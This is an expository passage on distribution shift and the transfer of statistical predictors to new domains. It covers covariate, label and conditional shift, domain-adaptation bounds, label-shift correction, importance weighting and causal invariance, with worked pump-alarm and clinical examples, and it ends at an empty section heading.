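# When Statistical Predictors Transfer to New Deployment Domains

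## What it means for a predictor to transfer

A statistical predictor is a rule, fitted to data, that turns measured inputs into a forecast of an outcome. Banks use such rules to forecast which loans will go unpaid, hospitals to estimate the risk of an operation, and engineers to predict which machine will break next. The people who fit the rule usually gather data in one setting and want forecasts in another, such as next year's patients, a second factory, or a new user's mailbox. Whether the rule will still work there is an old question. Medical statisticians call a rule that does transportable, and they check for this by external validation, scoring the rule on patients from another place or period. Computer scientists study the question as transfer learning, domain adaptation, or generalization under distribution shift.

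A predictor uses inputs X to predict an outcome Y. The source domain is the setting the training data came from, and the target domain is the setting where the predictor will be used. Each domain has a joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Any difference between the two joint distributions is called distribution shift. A predictor fitted in the source domain transfers if it remains good enough for its purpose in the target domain.

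In an invented example, engineers at a factory, plant A, train an alarm on vibration readings from their pumps. Five per cent of the pumps there fail. The alarm catches 90% of the failing pumps and stays silent for 95% of the sound ones, so 10,000 pumps divide as follows.

| | Pump fails | Pump is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| No alarm | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

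A pump that sets off the alarm has a 49% chance of failing (450 out of 925), and one that doesn't has about a 0.6% chance. Unlike the 49%, the 90% and 95% figures don't depend on how common failure is, because they describe failing pumps and sound pumps separately.

### Error, discrimination and calibration

The expected error of a predictor is its average loss over a domain, where a loss is a penalty for a wrong verdict. If the loss is 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one, the expected error is the chance of a wrong verdict. At plant A that is 525 out of 10,000, or 5.25%. Source error and target error are the expected errors over the source and target domains.

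Many predictors return a probability instead of a class label, so their discrimination and calibration also matter. Discrimination is how well the predictor ranks positive cases above negative ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% has the event.

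A predictor can have good discrimination and very poor calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women recruited after it was developed. Dividing all its forecasts by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change. But every forecast would then be below 1%, and a surgeon who relied on them would advise even the woman at highest risk against the more extensive operation.

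### Taking the joint distribution apart

Probability theory offers two ways to factor a joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors either as P(X)P(Y|X), the frequency of each input times the frequency of each outcome given that input, or as P(Y)P(X|Y), the frequency of each outcome times the frequency of each input given that outcome. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

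In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, suppose a driver knows how much petrol her car burns at each speed, then takes a job that puts her on the motorway every day. She drives at different speeds now, but the car still burns the same amount at any given speed.

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, far fewer people have influenza in July than in January, but those who have it cough and run a fever in much the same way.

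In conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the correct forecast for the same inputs is different. A two-bedroom flat of 80 square metres rents for very different amounts in Leipzig and London, so a rule that uses only size and number of rooms will be wrong in at least one of the two cities.

The categories overlap, because label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. For example, a patient with a cough and fever is less likely to have influenza in July than in January because influenza is rarer then. Anyone who knows the new frequency of the outcome can calculate the new forecasts with Bayes' rule. Plant A's 49% would change in this way if failures became rarer while failing pumps and sound pumps each vibrated as before.

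Shifts can also combine. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes a family of shifts in which the target probability of a pair (x, y) equals its source probability multiplied by one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. Covariate shift is the case where the y factor equals one, and label shift is the case where the x factor equals one. Any succession of covariate and label shifts stays inside the family. A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes may fall outside the family, for example when a vibration pattern accompanies wear in one make of pump but is harmless in another.

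Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, says the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking whether the part that should stay stable does. Calling a problem "covariate shift", for example, implies that P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, and that claim needs justification.

### Three claims that people run together

A report that a predictor "worked" in a new setting may mean that its error stayed the same, that it still beat the alternative, or that it still supported the decision it was built for. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

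The most literal reading of transfer is that the predictor's error stays constant. This can fail even when the predictor behaves exactly as before in every condition it meets. Poudel's (2026) preprint, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers a domain that mixes calm periods with crises. It shows that the change in error equals the change in the share of crises times the difference between the error in a crisis and the error in calm. Say a predictor errs 2% of the time in calm and 12% of the time in a crisis. If the share of crises rises from 10% to 30%, the overall error rises from 3% to 5%, even though the predictor and both conditions are unchanged. This identity is exact but of little use for predicting the loss of performance in advance. On 25 years of share-index data, Poudel found that the calculated penalty tracked the actual loss when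 it used the share of crises that later occurred, but an estimate from the training period alone showed no significant correlation.

Whether a predictor transfers also depends on the measure of error. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe the record of EuroSCORE, a model that forecasts death in hospital after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, but its average forecast rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A hospital could have used the model to rank patients for the whole decade, but if it had quoted the forecasts to them, it would by the end have been overstating the average risk nearly threefold.

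Whether a predictor beats the alternative is a separate question from whether its error stays the same, and answering it requires specifying the alternative. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a validation of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the data used to develop them to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. The typical model did worse on the new data but still ranked patients better than chance. For some predictors, even that advantage nearly disappears. The Wells score for deep vein thrombosis was developed for outpatients, and the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that it discriminated only slightly better than chance among inpatients.

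The comparison gives an odd result for the vibration alarm on the pumps. Even at the plant where the engineers fitted it, the alarm has a higher plain error than a rule that never sounds an alarm. That rule is wrong only about the 5% of pumps that fail, so its error is 5%, while the vibration alarm's error is 5.25%.

The alarm can still be worth using, because its two kinds of mistake have different costs. It catches 450 failures and triggers 475 needless inspections, so it saves money if averting one breakdown is worth slightly more than the cost of one needless inspection. Whether a predictor supports a decision always depends on this kind of trade-off. Clinicians using ADNEX often recommend extensive surgery when the forecast probability of malignancy reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated that way. Van Calster and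 colleagues stress that good discrimination and calibration do not by themselves show that a model should guide such decisions, and that no AUROC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful.

Someone choosing whether to use a predictor mainly needs to know whether it will support the decisions they base on it. It can still do so when its error rises, provided that few of the bad forecasts cross the threshold for action. It can also stop doing so when its error is unchanged. For example, if another plant keeps a spare beside every pump, a breakdown there costs little, and an alarm that predicts pump failures may no longer be worth the inspections it triggers.

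### Why training data cannot guarantee transfer

Suppose the engineers have flawless records from plant A and many vibration readings from a new plant, but no record of which pumps failed there. Could any fitting method guarantee a good predictor for the new plant?

No method of fitting could guarantee accurate forecasts for readings in a range that never occurred at plant A. Suppose there are two possible new plants whose pumps give identical readings, some of them in that range. Every pump in the range fails at one plant and is sound at the other. The engineers' data are the same in both cases, so any method of fitting gives them the same predictor. Each forecast it makes in the unfamiliar range is right at one plant and wrong at the other. Its error rates in that range at the two plants therefore add up to 100%, and at one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Zhao proves more generally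 that no learner restricted to source data can guarantee low error where the source domain has no cases and the target domain has some.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that checking whether the new inputs resemble the old ones is not enough to ensure that a predictor will transfer. Suppose the inputs are evenly spaced points along a line. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with outcome 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points. If the spacing is fine, any stretch of the line holds almost the same share of source points as of target points, so comparing the inputs reveals almost no difference. In one possible target domain every even point has outcome 1, and in another every even point has outcome 0. Both are consistent with the source data, and both satisfy the definition of covariate shift, because source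 and target share no inputs on which P(Y|X) could differ. Yet for any learning method and any amount of data, the method has at least an even chance, on one of these targets, of producing a predictor that is wrong at least half the time.

Surely no real pump switches back and forth between failing and staying sound as its vibration rises slightly. But this judgment relies on the belief that similar readings go with similar outcomes, which engineers get from mechanics and experience with machines, not from the sample from plant A. Such a belief is needed in ordinary problems too, not only in the example with odd and even points. When each case consists of many measurements, exactly the same inputs hardly ever occur twice, so the assumption of covariate shift alone rules out almost nothing. Ben-David and colleagues grant that adaptation to new domains works in practice. Their theorems concern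 what must be added to the training data before anyone can guarantee that it will work.

### A bound on the target error

A companion result from the same year gives conditions under which low source error does carry over. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider outcomes of the yes-or-no kind and a fixed class of candidate predictors, for instance all linear rules on the given inputs. For every predictor h in the class,

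target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The quantity d measures the distance between the two input distributions, relative to this class of predictors. Any two predictors in the class disagree with each other at some rate in the source domain and at some rate in the target domain. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of predictors, is ½d. The quantity λ is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor, which is the predictor in the class that minimizes that sum.

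The proof takes three steps. Call the best joint predictor h\*.

1. Whenever h is wrong in the target domain, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree in the target domain.
2. By the definition of d, that rate of disagreement exceeds the corresponding rate in the source domain by at most ½d.
3. In the source domain h and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree no more often than the source error of h plus the source error of h\*.

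Adding these gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h\*. When d is estimated from a finite sample of inputs, the bound has a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The engineers can estimate the source error from records at plant A that they held back from fitting. They can approximate d without any outcomes from the new plant by training a classifier to tell which plant a reading came from. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance. No such procedure exists for λ, as the odd and even points show. Suppose the candidate predictors are thresholds on the line. If the even points all have outcome 0, a threshold that forecasts 0 everywhere is perfect in both domains, and λ is zero. If the even points all have outcome 1, no threshold does well in both domains, and λ is close to one. The source data and the target inputs are identical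 in the two cases, so no calculation on them can give the right λ in both. Only outcomes from the target domain can distinguish the cases, and as Ben-David and colleagues remark, with enough of those to estimate λ accurately, there would have been no need to adapt a source predictor.

In their own experiment, they set λ aside based on a judgement about language. They trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews of one kind of product, then tested them on reviews of clothing. Shoppers use different vocabularies for books and deep fryers, but they praise both in similar words, so a single rule that works for every product probably exists. That judgement seems reasonable, but the results are a reason not to read the bound too literally. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The bound still ranked the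 sources correctly, as more distant sources led to more errors on clothing.

Its main use is to separate three possible causes of failure. The predictor may have been inaccurate in its original domain, the new inputs may be unfamiliar, or no single rule may work well in both domains. Fixing one of these can make another worse. Zhao points out that transforming the inputs until the two domains look alike reduces d, but can raise λ if the transformation discards information needed for the prediction.

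Chen and Xia (2026) extend this result in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. They observe that the usual measure of conditional shift is undefined where source and target inputs do not overlap, because it depends on source outcomes at inputs that never occur in the source. They instead use a technique called optimal transport to pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, then compare outcomes within the pairs. If small changes in the inputs produce only small changes in the forecast, this yields a bound that covers numerical as well as yes-or-no outcomes. An analyst can estimate the bound from samples, but the samples must include outcomes from both domains.

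### Why physical data often meet the assumptions

Predictors of physical quantities have some of the best records of transfer, and the bound may help explain why. The same physical laws hold everywhere, so a single good rule is likely to exist and λ may be small. Instruments can measure a physical system at many points and under many conditions, so the source data are more likely to cover what the target domain will contain. Many physical outcomes, such as rain, also don't change in response to forecasts. Any of these three conditions can fail while the others hold.

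Having the same laws in both domains helps a predictor transfer only if every quantity that varies between the domains is among its inputs. *When is Transfer Learning Possible?* (Phan, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) mentions a robot that learns to walk on Earth and then has to walk on Mars. Mechanics is the same on both planets, but the strength of gravity is not. A predictor without gravity among its inputs has Earth's value built into its coefficients, so for that predictor the move is a conditional shift.

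Coverage can fail even when the law relating inputs to outcome stays constant. In another example from Phan and colleagues, the outcome is always the sum of two inputs, but in the source domain the second input is always twice the first. A learner may then settle on the rule "twice the first input plus half the second", which is right on every source case. For inputs of 1 and 2, for example, both formulas give 3. But for a target case with inputs of 1 and 0, the learned rule gives 2, while the true outcome is 1. The learner could not have detected this error from source data, however many cases it had.

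Dense measurement does not help if measurement quality differs between the domains. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* describes what happens when only precision changes. If the inputs were more precise in the source than in the target, discrimination falls and the forecast probabilities are too extreme. If they were less precise in the source, discrimination tends to improve, but the forecasts are too close to the average. A model moved from plant A to a plant with better sensors could therefore rank pumps more accurately but still give the wrong probabilities.

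The pump alarm's forecasts affect the outcomes they predict, even though a pump is a purely physical system. When the alarm sounds, a mechanic replaces the bearing, and a pump that was about to fail keeps running. The maintenance log then shows an alarm with no failure after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

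## List what will differ in the new setting

Before using a predictor in a new domain, users can write down the population, the period, the instruments, the definition of the outcome, and the action that follows a forecast for both the source and target domains. They then classify each difference as covariate, label or conditional shift, because covariate shift and label shift have different corrections, and neither correction works if both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) have changed.

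For the pump alarm, on its way from plant A to an invented plant B, the list might look like this.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Old pumps, 5% fail | New pumps, 1% fail | Label, if failing pumps vibrate as before |
| Period | Cool months, 10% of records at high load | Hot months, 90% at high load | Covariate, if load is among the inputs |
| Instruments | Sensor on the bearing | Sensor on the motor casing | Conditional |
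| Outcome | The pump stops | A mechanic judges the bearing worn | Conditional |
| Action | Inspection the same day | Inspection at the monthly shutdown | Conditional, if inspections prevent failures |

Whether a change counts as covariate or conditional shift can depend on which variables are recorded. If nobody records load, for instance, the move from cool to hot months becomes a conditional shift, because the same vibration reading now comes from pumps under more strain. Unrecorded variables matter in medicine too. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) traces covariate shift to differences in how centres select patients and in who is available to select, and conditional shift to differing standards of care and to factors missing from the data, such as genomic alterations.

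The entry for instruments should include who decides to measure, and when. A hospital record contains a blood test only because someone ordered it, and ordering habits vary with training, policy and insurance. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) used laboratory tests from intensive-care patients' first 24 hours to predict later death. They trained models on weekday admissions and evaluated them on weekend admissions, when staff order tests in a different pattern. A model that also learned when tests were done, and which of 21 possible tests staff had ordered, transferred better than models that ignored the pattern.

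When the kind of shift is unclear, the direction of causation can help identify it. Worn bearings cause vibration, so a change in how many bearings are worn is plausibly a label shift. Load causes wear, so a change in load is plausibly a covariate shift.

### When only the outcome's frequency changes

If plant B differs only in the population row, just 1% of its pumps fail, but the alarm still catches 90% of the failing pumps and stays silent for 95% of the sound ones.

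| | Pump fails | Pump is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The alarm's precision, meaning the share of alarms that a failure follows, was 48.6% at plant A (450 out of 925) but is 15.4% at plant B (90 out of 585). For each failure caught, mechanics make about 5.5 needless inspections at plant B, compared with about one at plant A. The error rate would not show this drop in precision, since it falls slightly, from 5.25% to 5.05%.

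If the predictor returns probabilities, a short calculation corrects them. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

odds of failure given x = [P(x | fails) / P(x | sound)] × overall odds of failure

Under label shift the bracketed ratio is the same in both domains, so only the last factor needs replacing:

target odds given x = source odds given x × (overall target odds / overall source odds)

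The overall odds are 5 to 95 at plant A and 1 to 99 at plant B, so the multiplier is (1/99)/(5/95), or about 0.19. A forecast of 50% means odds of 1. At plant B those odds become 0.19, which is a probability of 0.19/1.19, or about 16%. Every forecast's odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of the pumps and the AUROC don't change.

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker apply this correction without refitting the model. They had in mind cases such as case-control studies, where researchers choose how many ill and healthy people to include, so the proportion who are ill differs from that in the population.

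The engineers may not know plant B's failure rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate it without any outcomes from the target. Call the unknown rate q. Alarms come from 90% of failing pumps and 5% of sound ones, and they sound for 5.85% of pumps at plant B, so

0.0585 = 0.90q + 0.05(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.01. The predictor can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. It only has to respond differently to failing and sound pumps, or, with more than two classes, to have an invertible confusion matrix (the table of how often the predictor assigns each class to cases of each true class). Saerens and his co-authors estimate the new frequencies by iteration: correct the forecasts with a guess at the frequencies, average the corrected forecasts to get a better guess, and repeat. In an earlier paper whose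 title begins with the same words, Latinne and colleagues (2001) report that the procedure raised the classification rate by 5.8% when a logistic regression labelled maps from remote-sensing data.

Both methods give a wrong answer, with no warning, if P(X|Y) has also changed. Suppose plant B's sensors are noisier, and the alarm goes off for 10% of healthy pumps and 10.8% of all pumps. The equation then gives a failure rate of 6.8% when the true rate is 1%, so the engineers would raise every forecast when they should lower it.

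### When only the inputs change

Now take the row for load alone, and assume that the outcome at any given reading and load is the same in both plants. Let e(x) be the predictor's chance of error at input x. The target error is the average of e(x) over the target's inputs, and multiplying and dividing by the source frequency turns it into an average over the source's inputs:

target error = Σ P_target(x) · e(x) = Σ P_source(x) · w(x) · e(x), where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

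Importance weighting counts each source record w(x) = P_target(x)/P_source(x) times, both when engineers estimate the target error and when they refit the predictor. The derivation requires e(x), the expected error at x, to be the same in both domains, which covariate shift guarantees. It also requires P_source(x) to be above zero wherever the target has cases.

With a single yes-or-no input, such as high or low load, the engineers can get the weights by counting. With many inputs, they can train a classifier to tell plant B's readings from plant A's, as they would to measure the distance between the two input distributions. If they train it on equal numbers of readings from each plant and it gives a reading an 80% chance of coming from plant B, that reading gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

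Weighting has a cost in precision. Take n independent records whose outcomes all have variance σ². Their plain average has variance σ²/n, while a weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)². Setting the two equal gives the number of unweighted records that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose plant A supplies 1,000 records, 100 of them at high load, and 90% of plant B's records will be at high load. Each high-load record gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the other 900 gets 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 100 × 81 + 900 × 1/81, or about 8,111. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/8,111, or about 123, because the 100 high-load records carry 90% of the total weight. With only ten high-load records, it would be about 12. With none, calculating the high-load weight would require dividing by zero.

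### Why readings alone cannot identify the shift

Two plants can have identical readings and still differ in which pumps fail, so readings alone cannot reveal a conditional shift. Even when the readings do change, they don't show which kind of shift changed them. Alarms sound for 9.25% of pumps at plant A and 5.85% at plant B. If this is label shift, 1% of plant B's pumps fail and the alarm's precision is 15.4%. If it is covariate shift and the alarm is the only input, a pump that sets off the alarm has a 48.6% chance of failing and one that doesn't has a 0.55% chance, as at plant A, so about 3.4% of plant B's pumps fail. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled data equally well, but the precisions they imply differ by a factor of three.

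A few outcomes can show which case applies. If mechanics follow up 40 pumps that set off the alarm, they should find about 6 failures in one case and about 19 in the other. A count far from both would suggest another kind of conditional shift.

More detailed readings can sometimes rule out label shift without outcome data. Under label shift, the target's readings are a mixture of plant A's failing and sound readings in some new proportion, so a pattern that no such mixture could produce rules it out. Covariate shift doesn't restrict the inputs in this way, so unlabelled data can never rule it out.

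### Tests that use outcomes from the target

With labelled records from both domains, an analyst can split a change in error into two parts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard formula. The first part, the covariate part, is how much the average error would change if only the inputs changed and the error at each input stayed the same as in the source. The second part comes from changes in the outcome given the inputs.

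For example, suppose a predictor errs on 2% of low-load records and 10% of high-load records at plant A, where 10% of records are at high load. Its overall error rate there is 2.8%. At plant B, where 90% of records are at high load, it errs on 2% of low-load records and 16% of high-load records, so its overall error rate is 14.6%. If only the loads had changed, the rate would have been 9.2%. So 6.4 points of the rise come from the change in load, and 5.4 points come from a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome at high load. Reweighting addresses only the 6.4 points.

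The formula requires knowing the source error at every target input, so it fails where the domains don't overlap. A common remedy is to compare the two domains only on inputs that are frequent in both. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use this idea to locate a conditional shift as well as measure it. They fit one model to each domain, weighting both samples towards the shared inputs, and look for inputs where the two models disagree. Their models of whether someone in California or Puerto Rico earns over $50,000 disagreed widely on college-educated people in business and education jobs.

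An average can also hide a failure in a small group, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* continues the decomposition within subgroups. A domain expert first sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest change worth detecting.

Another approach compares two classifiers, one that predicts a record's domain from the inputs alone and one that also uses the outcome. If the outcome helps to identify the domain once the inputs are known, P(Y|X) differs between the domains. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) develops this comparison into a measure with exact covariate and conditional parts. On an image data set, the measure detected deliberate corruption of 10% of the labels. Real differences between groups of human annotators were too small for it to detect reliably, so a null result doesn't establish that P(Y|X) is stable.

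The most detailed tests also require the most assumptions. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) start with a diagram of which variables cause which. For each variable, they weight the samples from the two settings so that its causes have the same distribution in both, then test whether the variable's average still differs. If it does, the change of setting affects the variable directly. The method needs a correct diagram and a small labelled sample from the target setting. When the researchers compared random splits of the same data, the test falsely detected a shift about 5% of the time, as intended.

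They applied it to a model that identifies skin conditions, trained on 12,024 American cases and tested on 1,843 from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same condition in similar patients. The gap in accuracy between age groups grew from about 1 percentage point to about 13. When they moved a model that predicts long stays from general to cardiac intensive-care units, several things again differed at once.

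### Which shifts occur in practice

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls combined shifts "more common than not in healthcare". The broadest counts come from tables of census and traffic data. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of source and target domains, mostly American states or cities, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of the pairs (80% according to their introduction), conditional shift accounted for over half of the fall. When they moved a predictor of taxi journeys from New York to Bogotá, accuracy fell by 16.1 points, and they attributed the whole fall to conditional shift. Covariate shift was prominent only when the source and target data came from different times. The accuracy of a predictor of public health insurance coverage fell by 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and conditional shift explained 13% of that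 fall.

The 87% describes pairs chosen because the predictor had done badly, so it isn't the share of all moves that involve conditional shift. Liu and colleagues found that predictors lost little performance in the demographic comparisons that earlier benchmarks used. They suggest that missing variables explain the pattern. A census record omits local economic conditions that affect income, whereas a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it. If so, conditional shift should be less common for images and text.

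Later work has mostly agreed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extended the study to eight data sets and 172 pairs and again found conditional shift the most common. Algorithms designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that reweighting recovered at most 15% of the lost performance and sometimes made the loss worse. The paper attributes this partly to small samples, which weakens it as evidence for conditional shift, because reweighting can fail even when the shift is purely covariate if it leaves too few effective records.

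*Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) found a different pattern in experiments that many laboratories repeated. It analysed 680 studies at 65 sites from two social science replication projects, predicting each site's result from another's. Reweighting by age, sex, education and similar variables did not explain the differences between sites. The 95% prediction intervals from reweighting contained the target site's result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals with no adjustment. Yet the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift when the researchers divided each by the natural spread of the quantity that had shifted.

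These findings are compatible because a smaller shift can change the outcome more if it acts on a quantity with a larger effect. Suppose the recorded inputs explain 10% of the variance of an outcome whose standard deviation is 1. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the unexplained part 0.95. A covariate shift that moves the explained part by 0.2 of its standard deviation changes the average outcome by 0.06, while a conditional shift that moves the unexplained part by 0.1 of its standard deviation changes it by 0.09. When inputs predict poorly, as they often do for human behaviour, conditional shift can cause most of the loss without being unusually large.

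### Many small random shifts

The size of the covariate shift may even help predict the size of the conditional shift. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, model the difference between domains as the sum of many small chance effects, such as local variations in recruitment. They divide the possible combinations of inputs and outcome into many small cells and multiply the probability of each cell by an independent random number. This changes both P(X) and P(Y|X) a little everywhere, in no particular direction. The average outcome within a group of cases changes most when the group is rare or its outcomes are noisy.

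In this model a source average misses the corresponding target average by a random amount with variance

(1/n + δ²) × variance of the outcome

where n is the number of source records and δ² is the strength of the random shift. Collecting more source data shrinks 1/n but not δ². If δ² is 1/400, even a million source records are worth no more than about 400 records from the target.

Assuming the same δ² applies to inputs and outcomes, an analyst can estimate it from the inputs alone. Unlabelled data can't reveal conditional shift without an assumption like this one. The analyst can partly check the assumption. If it holds, the standardized differences between the domains' averages should follow a bell curve wider than sampling error would produce. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, found roughly that pattern in five years of sales of 50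 items at ten shops.

A deliberate or systematic difference breaks the pattern, as when one site recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people, an example from Jin and colleagues. In *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) handle mixtures of random and systematic shifts by reweighting only for inputs whose averages differ by more than random shift would explain, and they treat the remaining differences as extra uncertainty. In one of the replication projects, the version of their method for purely random shifts cut the typical error by up to 40% compared with standard covariate adjustment. It also beat reweighting across American states, but its intervals were still too narrow for several of them, including California and New York. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that outcomes there may shift more than the inputs do, which would make an estimate of δ²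 from inputs too small. The support for the model is promising but narrow, since Rothenhäusler is an author of all four of these studies.

For records about people, then, conditional shift is the safer default assumption, and the list of differences needs an extra row for unrecorded variables that affect the outcome. Sometimes an analyst can measure such a variable. For example, if the same vibration indicates wear in one make of pump and nothing in another, recording the make may turn a conditional shift into a covariate shift, provided that plant A has pumps of both makes.

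## Decide which relationships should stay the same

After listing what differs between two domains, an analyst must judge which relationships those differences leave unchanged. Outcomes from the target domain would test this judgement, but there are often few or none before deployment, so the analyst has to rely on knowledge of how the data are produced. If plant B mounts its sensors on the motor casing, the engineers can expect the same wear to give a different vibration reading. They can still expect load to wear out bearings as fast as before, because the position of a sensor does not affect the bearing. Analysts can use causal models to turn this reasoning into rules for choosing inputs.

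### Every variable has its own mechanism

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for every influence that the model leaves out. A simple model of the pumps is

load = N1

wear = f(load, N2)

vibration = g(wear, N3)

These equations have a direction, unlike equations in algebra. Running a pump harder wears its bearing, but tapping the vibration sensor doesn't. A causal graph shows the same structure as arrows from causes to effects: load → wear → vibration.

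A variable's mechanism is its equation together with the distribution of its noise. Causal approaches to transfer assume that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. A new sensor changes g, and a hot summer changes the loads, but neither changes f. A conditional probability, however, can depend on several mechanisms. The chance that a bearing is worn given its vibration depends on how hard the pumps run, how fast load wears bearings and how the sensor responds, so a change in any of these can alter it. The chance that a bearing is worn given its load depends only on the mechanism for wear.

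The assumption that a relationship stays the same is more plausible for some changes than for others. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues give gene knockouts as a favourable case in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*. Disabling one gene directly changes that gene's expression and, as far as biologists know, leaves the mechanisms of the other genes intact. A model fitted to ordinary cells may therefore predict how strongly the other genes are active after the knockout. A move to a new hospital is a much less precise change, because it alters many things at once and nobody has a full list of them.

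### What it costs to rely on an effect

Suppose X1 is a pump's load, Y is the wear on its bearing and X2 is the vibration reading, each measured as a deviation from its average. They are related by

Y = X1 + U

X2 = aY + V

where X1, U and V are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. The number a is the sensitivity of the sensor, and it equals 1 in the source domain.

In the source domain, load gives an estimate of wear with an error variance of 1, and the vibration reading gives one with an error variance of 0.25. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight them in inverse proportion to their error variances, here 1 to 4. The full predictor is therefore 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2, with an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Load alone has an expected squared error of 1, so anyone choosing between these predictors on source data would pick the full one.

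Now the engineers take both predictors to a plant where a is different. Substituting the equations for Y and X2 gives the full predictor's mistake on each pump:

Y − 0.2·X1 − 0.8·X2 = 0.8(1 − a)·X1 + (1 − 0.8a)·U − 0.8·V

The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add up to the expected squared error:

error = 0.64(1 − a)² + (1 − 0.8a)² + 0.16

| Sensitivity a in the target | Error of the full predictor | Error of load alone |
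|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.96 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 1 (as in the source) | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 1 |

The error of the predictor that uses only load does not change with a, because a does not appear in the equation for Y. The full predictor has lower error only when a is between about 0.32 and 1.93. At a = 0 the sensor records only noise, but the full predictor still gives it a weight of 0.8.

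Magliacane and colleagues distinguish transfer bias, which comes from using a relationship that has changed, from incomplete-information bias, which comes from leaving out inputs that would have helped. Predicting from load alone has no transfer bias here, but it leaves out information that cuts the error by 80% when the sensor is the same.

Which risk matters more depends on how far *a* might move. Suppose the engineers expect *a* to be 1 on average, with a standard deviation of *s* from plant to plant. The full predictor's average error is then 0.2 + 1.28*s*², which stays below 1 as long as *s* is less than about 0.79, a large variation for a sensor. But if they have to guard against every possible value of *a*, load alone is safer, because the full predictor's error has no upper limit.

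### Marking what differs between the domains

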